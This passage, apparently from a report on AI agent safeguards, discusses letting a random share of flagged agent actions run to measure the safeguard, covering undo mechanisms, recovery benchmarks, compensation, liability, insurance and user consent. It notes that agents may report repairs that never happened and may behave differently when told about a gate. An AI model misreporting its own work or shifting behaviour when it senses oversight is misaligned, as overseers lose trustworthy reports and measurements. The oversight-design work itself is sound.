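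*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to groups of language-model agents. If a flight booking fails, it cancels the related hotel and train bookings. Because a model may lose track of what it did earlier in a long task, the system keeps a separate record of each operation, including the inputs and outputs, what depends on the operation, and what would reverse it. A related system, STRATUS, has a dedicated undo agent. According to Kang and colleagues, it keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

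A saga starts compensation when a step fails. If a shop refunds the wrong customer, every step succeeds and the payment provider reports no error, so the saga doesn't reverse the refund. A deployer running a holdout therefore needs a separate rule for deciding that a completed action was a mistake and for starting the compensation.

### One passed action, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that a $40 parcel never arrived. The agent prepares a refund, the safeguard flags it, and the random draw lets it through. A neighbour actually has the parcel, so the refund is an honest mistake. The holdout would handle this case in six steps.

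1. **Save the state.** The shop records the order, the original payment and any earlier refunds.
2. **Confirm the save.** A program reads the record back and checks that the shop has a way to collect the $40 again. If either check fails, the refund doesn't run. Waghmare and Sufi apply the same rule to saved files, and in their tests an edit whose save had failed never went ahead.
3. **Execute.** The shop sends one refund request with a unique identifier, so that the payment provider can recognise and ignore a repeat.
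4. **Observe.** The shop waits. On the sixth day the neighbour hands over the parcel and the customer writes to say so.
5. **Compensate.** With the customer's agreement, the shop charges the $40 again.
6. **Check what remains.** Someone other than the agent confirms that the shop collected $40 exactly once, and notes what the new charge did not repair, such as a processing fee and the customer's wasted time.

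The refund is compensable, since the customer received the money and could have spent it. The compensation worked because the customer was honest. A thief would not agree to the second charge, so this compensation is least likely to work in the cases the safeguard exists to stop. The deployer should therefore count the full $40 against the cap and plan to pay for whatever it can't recover.

The last step needs a separate observer because an agent may report a repair that didn't happen. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system in which an independent verifier checks fresh screenshots rather than the agent's report. The system restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents without a restore function failed to restore it in any of their three and five trials, respectively. The test was very small, and the agent and the verifier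 ran on the same underlying model, so they might make the same mistakes.

A sent email can't meet the third requirement for exact restoration once someone has read it. Zhai and colleagues still class it as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put anything that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders in R4. Correcting a wrong delivery date an hour later leaves almost nothing to repair, but a customer told that a faulty heater is safe may switch it on before the correction arrives. A safeguard can't reliably tell such emails apart, so R4, the stricter class, is the better default for a holdout.

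The deployer can delete a public post but cannot know who read or copied it. The effects that remain after deletion have no known limit, so the post is irreversible.

Revoking a permission can be hard to undo fully. Granting it again restores the access list, but the employee who lost access may have missed a deadline in the meantime, and the agent may lack the authority to grant what it could revoke. Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to access as R3.

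A leaked secret is harder to reverse. If an agent publishes a password, the deployer can change it to stop later misuse, but cannot undo what a stranger has already done with it. A customer's diagnosis cannot be changed, so the deployer cannot stop later misuse this way.

### How recovery works in practice

The most direct evidence comes from *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026). In public sources on 38 agent products and runtimes, it found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature during real work. Nineteen describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest are unclear. For features that roll back an agent's changes, one report in 15 describes a full recovery.

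These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 the only evidence from users is complaints on GitHub, where people post when something has gone wrong. The individual cases are still useful because they match the laboratory results. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it. A user of Kilo Code, another coding tool, found that reverting removed the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents.

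None of the 38 systems offers a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside services, so a shop that wants its agent to reverse refunds would have to build that itself. Plain logs had the best record, with a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no outright failures. They worked because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair it by hand. *Sagas* is nearly forty years old, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that researchers almost never measure how well rollback works.

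*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tests agents on lost confirmations, where the remote service carries out a request but the reply never reaches the agent, which can't tell whether to try again. Agents completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 47% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Agents that just retried produced duplicate effects, such as charging an account twice, in 53% of trials. In the three tasks where the service recognised repeated requests by their identifiers, agents using those identifiers recovered every time and caused no duplicates.

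The main experiment used two small open models, though Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial ones. This gap is why the refund in the example carries an identifier. The charge that reverses the refund needs one too. Plain sagas also handle this kind of fault badly. *Atomix* (2026) reports that, on 30 retail tasks with a fault rate of 30%, a system combining retries, compensation and duplicate checks completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, while a plain saga and several other methods completed between 0% and 7%.

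*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) tests a broader kind of repair. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks, each of which begins on a Linux desktop after an agent has already done something harmful, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. The agent must then repair the harm within 15 or 50 steps. The best system generated ten written plans and used a model trained on human preferences to pick one. When human judges compared two complete recoveries from the same harm, they preferred this system's to the unaided agent's an estimated 67% of the time.

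That ranks the systems but doesn't show how many of the 50 harms any of them fully repaired. In one task, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel. The recovering agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the error. This is a sensible response, but colleagues who opened the file have already seen the data.

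People also disagree about what a good recovery is. To train the preference model, annotators compared 1,130 pairs of written plans. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Overall, annotators favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. A deployer therefore can't rely on reviewers to decide afterwards whether an action was undone well enough, and should write down what state will count as restored before the action runs.

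### How long to wait before undoing

Reversing a passed action quickly limits the harm, but it also keeps the deployer from observing the full outcome, which is why it let the action run. Suppose a holdout lets an agent delete 200 folders that look abandoned, and people would eventually need ten of them: two in the first week, four more by the end of the month and the last four by the end of the quarter. If the deployer restores everything after a week, it sees two harms in 200, or 1%. If it waits a month it sees 3%, and only after a quarter does it see the true rate of 5%.

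The deployer reversed the other eight deletions in time, but they may still have done harm. The deployer should therefore record them as "no harm seen in seven days" rather than "no harm".

A deployer could leave each action in place until the first sign of trouble and then reverse it. The deployer could still count the harmful actions, but not measure how severe the harm would have been. If a colleague reports a missing folder and gets it back within the hour, the deployer learns that someone needed it, but not how much harm losing it permanently would have done.

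The deployer also distorts the count if it reverses actions that look worrying before anything has gone wrong, because the actions left in place are then the ones that looked safest. It should therefore fix the observation window before the random draw and log every early reversal with its reason.

The window has to be long enough for harm to show but short enough that the action can still be undone. A mistaken refund may be noticed within days, whereas Manapat allowed two months for card fraud. Undoing an action gets harder with time, as backups expire, customers close accounts and other people build on the change. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone edits a file, the chance of a later edit is 30% after a week and 79% after 30 days. By then, restoring the whole saved file will probably erase somebody's work. If an action can no longer be undone by the time harm would normally show,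 it should not be in the holdout.

How the deployer saves the old state also affects what it can observe. An overlay file system keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them, so discarding the layer undoes everything. But other programs still see the old files, so the changes can't cause the harm that the holdout is meant to measure. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "inverse overlay", which writes the changes to the real files at once and keeps the old versions in the layer. Everyone works with the changed files, and the user can undo the changes much later, as long as there is disk space for the old copies.

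Their design could also compare version numbers to detect whether someone has since changed a file. It would have more trouble with indirect conflicts. For example, if an agent installs a software package and a colleague then installs another that depends on it, removing the first breaks the second. Gyawali and colleagues add that calls to outside services can't easily be undone, so an inverse overlay doesn't help with refunds.

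For deletions, the deployer can get much of the information with little of the harm by hiding the folder instead of erasing it, watching for attempts to open it, and restoring it at the first attempt. The person who needed the folder loses a few minutes, and the deployer learns that the deletion would have mattered. This method would miss a colleague who hears that the folder is gone and redoes the work without trying to open it, or a scheduled program that needs the folder less than once per observation window.

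The possible loss on a refund is $40 from the moment the money leaves. Waiting doesn't increase that loss, although it may make the money harder to recover. Since the deployer has already counted the full $40 against the cap, it can wait the two months. When a loss grows with time, as it does for an employee locked out of a system, the deployer should reverse the action at the first sign of harm. If the loss could exceed the cap before anyone noticed, the action should stay blocked.

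### Which actions could enter

R1 actions are the best candidates. In recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 additions to files. Only 15 of these simple edits, about a quarter, met their conditions for a private file with a saved copy. All 15 were restored exactly in simulation.

R2 actions could enter the holdout if the deployer has written the compensating transaction in advance and the cap covers both what that transaction doesn't reverse and the possibility that it fails. A small refund, for example, would qualify. R3 and R4 actions should stay out, which excludes public posts, changes to access and anything that discloses information. Messages to outsiders should also stay out.

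R0 actions leave nothing to undo, but a harmless read can be the first step in a leak. Waghmare and Sufi's guard therefore tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data outside, unless the deployer has approved the destination. A holdout that randomises whole tasks needs the same precaution. If the draw releases a task, it should release only its eligible calls, and the safeguard should keep blocking the rest.

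The R1 labels need testing first because the review changed 30 of 31. The deployer can test them on a disposable copy of its own system by running the action, having someone else make a change, and then running the undo. The test passes only if the agent's change is gone and the other person's is still there. At 95% confidence, 30 passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, and it takes about 300 passes in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Scripts can run 300 rehearsals of a file edit overnight. Refund software is also easy to rehearse, but the deployer can learn how often the money comes back only from real customers.

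## Making the deployer bear the losses

If the shop in the headphones example can't recover a refund it let through, the shop itself loses the money, so the third condition changes nothing. But suppose the shop also hosts outside sellers and takes refunds from their accounts. When the agent refunds a customer who lied, the seller loses $80 on an action that the shop's safeguard flagged and the shop chose to run. The third condition makes the shop cover that loss.

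### A promise, a reserve and a policy

The shop can take on the loss in three ways. It can promise to repay sellers, but the promise is worth little if the shop goes bankrupt or refuses to honour it. It can self-insure by setting aside $189,000, the maximum for the whole experiment. Holding that money in trust is safer than keeping it in the shop's ordinary account, where other creditors could claim it. Or the shop can pay an insurer a premium to take on losses. The insurer's contract is with the shop, though, and the insurer pays only for losses described in the policy.

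*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposed standard that combines similar tools. An escrow account holds an agent provider's fee until someone verifies the work, and the provider posts collateral before its agent can touch a user's money. For riskier jobs, an underwriter charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user. The researchers behind the standard expect pricing that risk to be the hard part.

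A capped holdout largely avoids the pricing problem, because the deployer can set aside the maximum loss. Insurance is most useful against losses that are rare and too large for a firm to absorb. If one in five passed refunds is fraudulent, an insurer would charge at least the $30,000 or so that the shop should already expect to lose. A policy would be more useful if the cap failed, for example if a passed action carried a hidden loss of $500,000.

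### Existing compensation schemes

In April 2026, American Express announced a promise of this kind for purchases that AI agents make with its cards, but only for "the future". Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cardholder must use an agent registered with the company, and the agent must send a record of what the cardholder asked for and approved. If the purchase departs from that record, the company will cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. The cardholder must first try to return the item, and the company may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" item.

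This promise is too narrow for a holdout. It covers purchases that depart from the cardholder's instructions, but a flagged action can follow instructions exactly and still do harm, as when a user asks an agent to buy a camera from what turns out to be a fake shop. It also doesn't cover outsiders. The approved record is worth copying because both sides can check the purchase against it.

Other financial firms leave the loss with the customer. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents from its customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). According to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), the bank has also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes similar warnings from major US banks.

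Medical research has a longer history of compensating people harmed by experiments. The European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials requires member states to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or something similar. Under US federal rules, researchers running studies with more than minimal risk must tell participants whether compensation is available, but they don't have to offer any. Guidelines from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association recommend that companies pay for injuries that a trial probably caused, even if the patient can't prove negligence. The recommendation doesn't cover a drug's failure to work.

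Both parts of the British approach suit a holdout. A seller shouldn't have to prove that the shop was careless, since the shop deliberately let the flagged refund through. An honest customer whose refund stays blocked has no claim under the promise, because the safeguard would have blocked that refund anyway.

Financial regulators have considered something very close to the third condition. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, set out four ways to protect customers while firms test new products on them:

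1. Customers give informed consent after hearing about the risks and the available compensation.
2. The firm and the regulator agree on protections case by case.
3. Customers keep their usual rights, including complaints to an ombudsman and a compensation scheme if the firm fails.
4. The firm pays for all losses and shows that it has the money to do so.

The FCA acknowledged that the fourth option protects customers best but preferred the second. It feared that only large firms could afford full compensation, and that customers with nothing to lose might behave differently and distort the test. The worry about distortion also applies to a holdout, but cost is less of an obstacle because a small deployer can run a small one. A $5,000 reserve covers 50 passes at $100 each.

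Later guidance, the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, moved closer to full protection for ordinary consumers. Under the standards, these consumers should not bear the risks of testing, and only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their compensation. Consumers also keep access to the ombudsman, so the firm doesn't make the final decision on whether it owes them money.

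### Terms of a workable promise

The shop could offer the following terms.

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| Which losses count? | Money lost, fees and other costs of putting things right, and a fixed $10 for time |
| Who has to prove what? | The claimant shows the loss; the shop pays unless its records show that no passed action caused it |
| How quickly does the shop pay? | Within ten days, before it tries to recover the money from anyone else |
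| Who can claim? | Anyone who lost out, including sellers and people who have never used the shop |
| Is there an upper limit? | No |
| Who settles disputes? | Someone independent of the shop |
| What does a claimant give up? | Nothing; accepting payment waives no legal rights |

The shop should carry most of the burden of proof because only the shop knows which actions its random draw released. Even the shop may struggle to establish what happened because, as Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents leave thin records and don't behave the same way every time. If the records can't settle a claim, the shop should pay, which also gives it a reason to keep better records.

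The shop has to pay sellers for their losses before the experiment ends. It may need two months to find out whether a refund was fraudulent, but a seller who is $80 short may have a bill due next week. The shop can pay first and reclaim the money if the seller's claim proves false.

The promise has no upper limit because the $100 cap determines which actions may run, not how much the shop owes when one goes wrong. If a faulty refund tool takes $8,000 from a seller instead of $80, the shop owes the seller $8,000. Limiting the payment to $100 would leave the seller with a $7,900 loss caused by the shop's misjudgement.

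The $10 for time counts towards the cap. An $80 refund, $10 in fees and $10 for time come to $100, so the payment provider's limit on each refund has to fall from $90 to $80.

### Does full compensation prevent a wrong?

A deployer that honours these terms might argue that its holdout wrongs nobody. The argument has two premises:

1. An action wrongs a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
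2. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off.

It follows that a fully compensated person has not been wronged.

The first premise is too strong. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and leaves its market price on your doormat, you may be no poorer, but the neighbour has still wronged you. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explain the difference in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must get its owner to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it without the owner's agreement but must pay a price set by an outsider, such as a court. A property rule protects a house from a neighbour who wants it, but only a liability rule protects it from a government that needs the land for a road.

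The shop's promise puts the seller's $80 under a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed justify such rules mainly on the ground that bargaining is sometimes impractical. Drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian they might hit, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for certain accidents. That reasoning doesn't apply to the sellers, because the shop already has contracts with them and could ask. It fits outsiders better, such as a neighbour who becomes involved because a parcel went to the wrong door. Payment is therefore a reasonable substitute for agreement only where the shop could not practically have asked.

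Calabresi and Melamed also consider why the law punishes thieves instead of just making them pay for what they took. If payment were enough, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will. A deployer that could have asked first but chose to pay afterwards would be doing much the same.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society shouldn't let people violate others' rights as long as they fully compensate the victims. One of his answers is that if people could break others' arms and pay for it afterwards, everyone would fear it, and those whose arms were never broken would not be compensated for their fear.

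Fear matters little for an $80 refund, because a seller who trusts the shop to repay the money has hardly anything to be afraid of. It matters much more for an agent that might forward private messages, since a promise of payment would reassure few people. A deployer could add to its list of forbidden actions any that people would still dread even if they were certain of compensation.

Nozick also objected to how compensation divides the gains. Full compensation only leaves the victim no worse off, whereas someone who can refuse a deal can demand a share of the benefit. The shop may learn something worth thousands of dollars, while the seller only gets back the $80 they lost. The shop could share the gain by paying every participating seller a small fee. That is safer than paying $100 for each $80 loss, which would reward people for having losses.

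Neither argument rules out a holdout. Nozick accepted that banning every action that puts others at risk would make normal life impossible. But the deployer still has to explain why it didn't ask first, no matter how much it pays.

### Losses that money doesn't repair

The second premise, that full compensation leaves a person no worse off, is plausible for a missing $80 but less so for other losses, even small ones.

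A seller who spends an hour tracing a missing payment gets $10 under the promise. That may be generous to one seller but too little for another, who may have missed a job interview because of the search. The shop could let sellers claim larger losses that they can document, but it can't know beforehand what an hour is worth to each of them. It can limit the problem by finding and fixing errors itself, so that sellers don't have to.

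The holdout already excludes actions that disclose information, but checking outcomes can also invade people's privacy. To find out whether a customer lied about a parcel, the shop might read the customer's messages or check where their phone was that day. There is no obvious price for that intrusion, and payment wouldn't undo it. So the shop should look only at information it would use in an ordinary refund dispute.

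**Reputation.** Suppose each refund lowers a seller's rating, and lower-rated sellers appear further down in search results. A mistaken refund then loses the seller future sales that nobody can count. Returning the $80 doesn't restore those sales, but the shop controls the ratings and can exclude passed refunds from them. The deployer has no such control over a reputation that depends on what outsiders believe, which is another reason to keep messages to outsiders out of the holdout.

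The shop should check the outcome of every passed action and pay for any harm without waiting for a claim, because some victims never notice their loss. Suppose 100 passed refunds each wrongly take $80 from a seller, and only 20 sellers notice and claim. The shop pays $1,600, and the other 80 sellers remain $6,400 out of pocket. If the shop also measures harm by counting claims, it will underestimate how much its safeguard prevents. With a pass-through probability of 5%, each passed refund represents 20 flagged ones, so the shop would estimate that the safeguard prevents $32,000 of harm when the true figure is $160,000.

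### What paying does to incentives

Making the deployer pay for harm should make it more careful, because it then has a financial reason to invest in testing and monitoring. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes this incentive as a basic purpose of negligence law. The incentive weakens when victims go unpaid. For example, a shop that compensates only 20 of 100 victims bears about a fifth of the cost of its mistakes.

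The shop also measures the harm it pays for. Each harmful refund it records costs it at least $80 and adds $1,600 to its estimate of the harm the safeguard prevents. The finance team therefore has a reason to find few harmful refunds, while the team that built the safeguard has a reason to find many. Someone outside both teams should decide which refunds were harmful, using rules written before the experiment starts.

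Users might also become careless, as the FCA feared. Economists call this moral hazard, and *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several models of cyber insurance that try to limit it. The effect should be small for most users of a holdout, since with 21 passes a day, a user who stops checking the agent's work is covered for only about one action in 48,000. The shop shouldn't reveal which actions it has passed until it has observed the outcome, because users who knew earlier could relax exactly when they are covered. American Express faces a bigger problem because it promises to cover every eligible purchase, but it requires cardholders to try a return first, which gives them some reason to stay careful.

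Deliberate fraud is more worrying. Suppose a customer working with a seller buys $80 of goods that the seller never sends, then asks for a refund. If the refund passes, the money only moves from the seller back to the customer. But if the shop has promised to cover the seller's loss, it also pays the seller $80, and the pair is $80 ahead. With a 5% chance of passing, this takes 20 flagged requests on average, which a script can easily send. The shop can reduce the damage by applying its $200 limit to sellers as well as customers, and by investigating pairs who appear together more than once. Faster payment makes this fraud easier, so the shop may need to hold back payments to new sellers.

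A deployer that pays for losses also has a reason to choose actions from which it learns little. A $5,000 reserve covers 500 refunds of $10 or 62 refunds of $80. Choosing the $10 refunds gives a larger sample, but people may be more willing to lie for $80. The loan officers in the South African experiment, whose pay depended partly on repayment, had a similar reason to avoid risky applicants. The shop should set the pass-through probability for each price range in advance and report how many refunds went through in each.

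### What the law already requires

Without a promise, a person who loses money has to rely on the law. Li explains that courts generally attribute an agent's actions to the person or company that uses it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline refused to honour this and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

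California has since closed off this kind of defence. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The change is modest, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which the defence had succeeded, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly to blame.

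A deployer running a holdout would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because its own safeguard had flagged the action and its log would record that it let the action run anyway. But a seller who has lost $80 is unlikely to sue, and US negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

European law has a similar gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI systems, without proof of fault. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death and injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally.

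The European Parliament and Council's directive does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy, so a seller's missing $80 falls outside it. If an agent deletes someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim, but perhaps not for material loss if a backup restores them for free. A business that loses its database, as PocketOS did, has no claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim and the data was for professional use.

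Where the directive does apply, it could make it hard for a manufacturer to avoid liability for a holdout. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and a safeguard with a holdout deliberately lets some flagged actions through. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about an action its own software had flagged. It can't use contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person, and it owes that person the same amount even if a third party, such as a thief, contributed to the damage.

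The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that develop a product for their own use or sell it under their own name, but a shop that buys a finished agent may not qualify. Running the holdout could make the shop a manufacturer, because a company that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Letting flagged actions through might be such a modification if it adds a risk that the original maker had not foreseen. No court has ruled on this yet.

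Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament. A separate directive on AI liability might have helped people with other kinds of claim, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to revive it.

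The law therefore helps least with small financial losses, which are the main kind that a capped holdout allows, so sellers need a promise they can enforce as a contract.

### Would an insurer pay?

The standard US general liability policy, which a deployer may already have, is poorly suited to covering losses from the holdout. It pays for bodily injury and accidental damage to physical property, which usually doesn't include electronic data, so neither the seller's missing $80 nor a deleted folder would qualify. The policy also generally excludes liability that a business has only because it agreed to it in a contract, so it wouldn't cover a promise to pay regardless of fault.

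It also excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Suppose an agent manages the heating in a shared greenhouse, and the safeguard flags an instruction to lower the temperature overnight. The random draw lets the instruction through, and a tenant loses $90 worth of plants. The deployer didn't want the plants to die, but it knew that its safeguard had predicted harm. Some courts ask what the policyholder actually believed, and others ask whether a reasonable person would have known that harm was practically certain. A flag that is right 10% of the time wouldn't show that the deployer expected this particular loss. The insurer has a better argument if the flag is right 80% of the time, as in Manapat's invented figures. And over hundreds of passes some losses are practically certain, so an insurer could treat them as a planned expense.

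Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest covers bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is narrower and leaves cover for injury and property damage in place. Both apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model easily meets that definition, so a policy with the broad exclusion probably wouldn't pay for the plants.

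These exclusions are optional, but Insurance Journal reports that more insurers are applying to state regulators to use them. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber risk, when general policies covered hacking by default until insurers excluded it and sold separate cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers still carry much of the risk from agents under existing policies without having priced it.

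Cyber insurance has a different gap, because most policies require a security event, such as a break-in or data theft by an employee. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it, and that some insurers may not count a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a cyber event. A passed action closely matches this case, since the agent had permission to use the tool and the deployer chose to let the action run.

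Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover specifically for AI problems such as poor model performance and false outputs, according to Claims Journal. Zhu argues that the price of such cover should depend on how much authority an agent has and what approvals it needs before acting. A holdout weakens one of those controls, so the deployer has to tell the insurer about it. An insurer that learns of it only after a loss may refuse to pay. The deployer should get written confirmation that the policy covers passed actions, including any whose losses exceed the cap.

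The shop's own promise could also count as insurance, which would require a licence. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) explains that US states differ on this and that the law on AI guarantees is unsettled. Regulators generally ask whether the promise is incidental to the company's main business and whether the company controls the risk it covers. A promise looks more like insurance if it carries a separate fee or a payout far larger than the product's price.

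A free promise to repair damage from the shop's own experiment probably doesn't count as insurance, although having no upper limit weakens that case. If the shop charged sellers $2 a month and covered fraud on every sale, it would look much more like an insurer.

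## Telling users and asking their consent

The fourth condition requires the deployer to tell users about the holdout before any action taken on their behalf can enter it. The shop could do this with one line in its terms of service, without asking anyone's permission. This is too weak for the sellers, because their money is at risk and the shop could easily ask for their consent.

### Four ways to disclose a holdout

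| Practice | When people learn of the holdout | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| General clause, such as "we may test changes to our services" | When they sign up, if they read the terms | Leave the shop |
| Specific opt-in | Before it starts | Refuse, or join and leave later |
| Notice after a passed action | Once the shop knows how the refund turned out | Check the outcome and claim any loss |
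| Public report | After it ends | Judge whether the shop should run another |

A seller who read the general clause would not learn that the shop sometimes pays refunds it suspects are fraudulent. Only the opt-in lets a seller keep selling without taking that risk.

Notifying sellers after a passed action is too late to replace consent, but it informs those who would never have noticed a missing $80. The shop sends the notice only after it has observed the outcome. A seller who files a claim before then will find out earlier, because the payment reveals that the refund was part of the holdout.

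The public report is for everyone else, including customers and other deployers. It should give the number of refunds passed, the losses, the payments to sellers and any action that broke the cap. If the shop promises the report in advance, a bad result will be harder to hide.

The shop needs the last three practices but not the general clause. Its terms still must not contradict the experiment. For example, a promise in the terms that the shop blocks suspicious refunds would be false while the holdout runs.

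### What the notice would say

The shop could send this to each seller:

> Our software blocks refunds that look fraudulent. Some of them are probably honest, and we don't know how many. To find out, we want to let some of them, picked at random and fewer than one in ten, go through for 90 days. If you join, we may refund a customer from your account even though our software has flagged the request. We will make at most two of these refunds from your account, each for $80 or less, and they won't affect your rating. We will check every one, so you don't have to spot mistakes. If a refund turns out to be wrong, we will repay you in full, with any fees and $10 for your time. If you disagree with a decision about repayment, someone outside our company will settle it. We will look only at information we would use in an ordinary refund dispute. We will tell you about each refund once we know how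 it turned out, which may take two months. You don't have to join, and you can leave at any time without giving a reason. Neither choice will affect your fees or your service. If you leave, we will delete your details from the study but keep an anonymous count of what happened. You can join by ticking the box.

The words "even though our software has flagged the request" give sellers the main reason they might refuse. If the shop softened them to say that it is testing improvements to its refund process, the notice would be true but would hide that reason. The shop can check whether the notice works by asking a few sellers what could happen to their money. If they don't mention flagged refunds, their consent isn't informed.

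### Who has to agree

An honest customer can only gain from a passed refund, so telling customers about the holdout on the refund page is enough. Asking them to opt in would also screen them poorly, since thieves would be the most likely to agree.

One person may install a coding agent that works in folders many others share. A company can agree to a holdout on its own files, but an employee can't agree on behalf of a colleague who keeps personal documents in the same folder.

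Getting consent from the recipient of an email is harder still. The deployer often doesn't know who the recipient will be until the agent writes the message, and the sender can't consent on the recipient's behalf. The holdout already excludes messages to outsiders, and the lack of consent would be a reason to exclude these messages even if the deployer could recall them.

A workable rule is to pass an action through only if everyone it could foreseeably harm, other than the deployer, has agreed to take part. The deployer has to rely on compensation for outsiders it couldn't have asked, such as a neighbour who receives a parcel by mistake.

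### Why the deployer should not tell the agent

If an agent is told that some of its flagged actions will run, it may propose riskier actions, or it may treat this as a sign of a test and act more carefully. Either way, the shop would be measuring behavior that differs from the agent's normal behavior.

The relevant assumption, which Zhao and colleagues call "no anticipation", is that when a deployer changes a gate, nothing it leaves in place, including the agent, may receive information about which change it made. Announcing the gate in the agent's prompt violates this assumption.

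To see whether this matters, they ran 400 tasks three times each with the same random seeds: once with every call allowed to run, once with a gate that ended the episode at the first call with a high risk score, and once with the same gate announced in the prompt. The unannounced gate ended 153 episodes (38%), consistent with the prediction from the logs, and the announced gate ended 181 (45%). The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 12 percentage points.

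So the agent ran into the gate more often when it knew about it, the opposite of what a deterrent should do. Zhao and colleagues caution that the cause may be the altered prompt rather than anticipation of the gate. Harm occurred in ten episodes in every condition, including the one with no blocking, so the test also provides little evidence about harm. It used one small open model and told it about a stricter gate, whereas a holdout loosens the gate. The result is enough reason not to mention the holdout in the agent's prompt, but not enough to predict which way an informed agent would skew the results.

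The shop also has to keep the notice off any pages the agent can search, and confirm a passed refund in the same words as an ordinary one. A customer might ask the agent whether the shop ever pays refunds it has flagged. An agent that doesn't know about the holdout may say no, and the shop would then have deceived the customer. A simple filter could send such questions to a person or reply with a prepared answer.

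### What a thief learns from the notice

The notice gives a thief whose refund is blocked a reason to keep trying, when the thief might otherwise assume that the next one will be blocked too. At a pass-through probability of 5%, each flagged $80 request is worth $4 to the thief on average.

The cap still limits the total loss, but fraud attracted by the notice would distort the measurement. If 20% of the 37,800 eligible requests would have been fraudulent without the notice, another 10,000 fraudulent requests would raise the share to 37%. The shop would then credit its safeguard with stopping fraud that the experiment had attracted. It could detect this by publishing the notice two weeks before it lets any flagged requests through. A jump in flagged requests during those weeks would suggest that the notice was attracting thieves.

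The shop can also withhold some details. A fair test is whether knowing the detail would have changed an honest seller's choice. A seller with a two-refund limit and a promise of repayment would hardly care whether the pass-through probability was 3% or 5%, so telling them "fewer than one in ten" is enough, but they might well object if it turned out to be 60%.

Under this test, the shop can withhold the exact probability, the safeguard's thresholds and the signals it relies on, but it must disclose that the holdout exists, what kinds of action it involves, the possible loss and who pays. It could give the exact figures to an auditor beforehand and publish them in the final report. Staff can decline to give a figure, but they can't give a false answer, such as telling a seller who asks that the shop blocks every suspicious refund.

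### Whether people object to experiments

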